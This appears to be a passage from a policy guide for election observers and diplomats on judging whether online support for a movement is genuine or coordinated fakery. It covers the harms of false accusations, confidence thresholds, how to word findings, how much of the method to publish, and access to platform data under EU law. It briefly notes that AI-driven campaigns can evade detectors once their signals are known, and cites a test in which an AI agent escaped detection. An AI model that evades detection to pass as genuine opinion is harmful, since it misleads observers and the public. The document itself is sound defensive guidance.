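Dismissing a real movement as bots can do as much harm as mistaking bots for a real movement, and the people harmed may never be able to correct the record. In Bolivia, users labelled real people as bots because their accounts were new. A foreign ministry that makes the same mistake gives the movement's opponents an official source to quote. EODS warns that state authorities often use laws against disinformation and false news to target online activists. In the Philippines, the election commission filed a cyber libel complaint against a local candidate who had raised concerns that voting machines could be hacked. Such a complaint can lead to eight years in prison. A foreign report naming "fake accounts"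 could become evidence in a similar case.

Governments can also exploit suspicion by dismissing footage of a real crowd as AI-generated. This claim becomes more believable each time investigators expose a fake. NDI's guide uses the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a guilty person gets from dismissing real evidence in this way.

An accusation of fakery should therefore have its own threshold. If wrongly calling a movement fake does four times as much harm as failing to expose a fake, an office should make the accusation only when it is more than 80 per cent sure. If it also requires 80 per cent confidence before endorsing support as genuine, it will often do neither, and can then describe what it found.

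When the evidence justifies an accusation, the report should direct it at the accounts, not the cause they promote. "About 3,000 of the 15,000 accounts probably belong to one campaign" allows that the other 12,000 may be genuine. The next sentence should give any independent evidence of support, such as strikes, votes or surveys. If contact would not endanger anyone, the office can also ask the movement for an explanation before publishing, since the accounts may turn out to belong to volunteers sharing text from a public website.

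A report should describe conduct that the analyst observed. It may be fair to say that the members of a group of devoted supporters "post abuse in coordination" but not that they "are fake." EODS notes in its toolkit that coordinated sharing can also be benign, as when many pages pass on an important announcement from an election authority.

Mistakes will still happen, so an office should keep a list of everyone who received the finding. If it later learns that the 3,000 accounts it reported as bots belonged to students, it has to tell the same embassies, ministers and partner governments directly, because they are unlikely to see a correction on a website.

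### How much of the method to publish

Election observers have to show how they reached their conclusions, because candidates who dislike the findings will challenge them. EODS, in its toolkit, treats openness about how analysts chose suspicious accounts as essential to the mission's neutrality. The Philippine mission published its criteria for selecting accounts, the number of each type and the names of its software. Such detail helps readers find problems. For example, the report's main text gives 276 posts by the election commission and an annex gives 391, apparently for the same six weeks.

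But the people running a campaign can read the report too. NDI warns that once designers of generative AI know what signs a detector looks for, they can remove them. Secrecy helped in the survey tests by Zhang and colleagues, where the only AI agent that always escaped detection was built by someone who had seen every test.

A sensible rule is to publish the checks that remain hard to beat even when a campaign knows about them. A campaign gains little from learning that an office relies on random-sample surveys or honest vote counts, and much more from learning the exact settings at which software flags an account.

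An office can safely publish the platforms and dates it covered, the numbers of posts, accounts and groups, the error rates of its tools and its estimated range for genuine support. It can release keywords once monitoring ends. It should withhold detector settings and test posts. It should also withhold account names, because publishing those could expose real people to arrest. An outside reviewer who agrees to confidentiality can check the withheld material. The weight the office gives online support is also worth publishing, to deter fakery.

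NDI also asks groups to state what they did not monitor. Groups can easily leave this out when a long list of figures makes a report look thorough, but observers need to know whether, for example, the sample excluded the country's most popular messaging app.

### Access to platform data

Platforms could answer many of these questions from their own records of login locations, shared devices and the people who manage a page. Outsiders usually see only public posts, and fewer of them than a few years ago. Twitter ended free access to its data feed in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and election monitors used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Academic and non-profit researchers can apply to use its replacement, the Meta Content Library.

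Commercial listening tools fill part of the gap, but NDI reports that they are increasingly expensive for civic groups. The tools collect public material and can miss personal profiles. EU missions leave out WhatsApp and other messaging services for privacy reasons, although Philippine candidates formed many support groups on Messenger and WhatsApp. Many researchers who study TikTok have resorted to watching feeds by hand.

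Records of political advertising are also incomplete. According to the EODS toolkit, Google publishes them for the EU and only twelve other countries, which do not include the Philippines. Meta and Google report spending and views as ranges, so analysts cannot calculate exact totals.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers the strongest legal rights to platform data. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must let qualifying researchers, including those at non-profit bodies, use data that is already public. Since 29 October 2025, researchers at recognised research organisations have also been able to apply through national regulators for data that is not public. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data.

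Platforms have been slow to comply. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain public data. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the act, including obstructing researchers' access.

The act is strong but of limited use to outside observers, because it covers only research on risks within the EU. A study of what Filipinos think of a senator would not qualify by itself, but a study of whether fake foreign opinion is distorting European public debate might, since the act counts harm to civic discourse and elections among those risks. Ministries and risk firms are not independent research organisations, so they would need a university to apply. Applications also take time, so this route is better suited to checking past judgements than to giving urgent advice.

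In urgent cases, an embassy can ask the platform narrow questions, such as how many of the accounts behind a hashtag share a device, or what proportion log in from inside the country. The platform could answer with totals, without revealing anyone's identity. If it refuses, the report should record the question and the refusal, and the analyst should keep a wide range for the estimated share of fake accounts.
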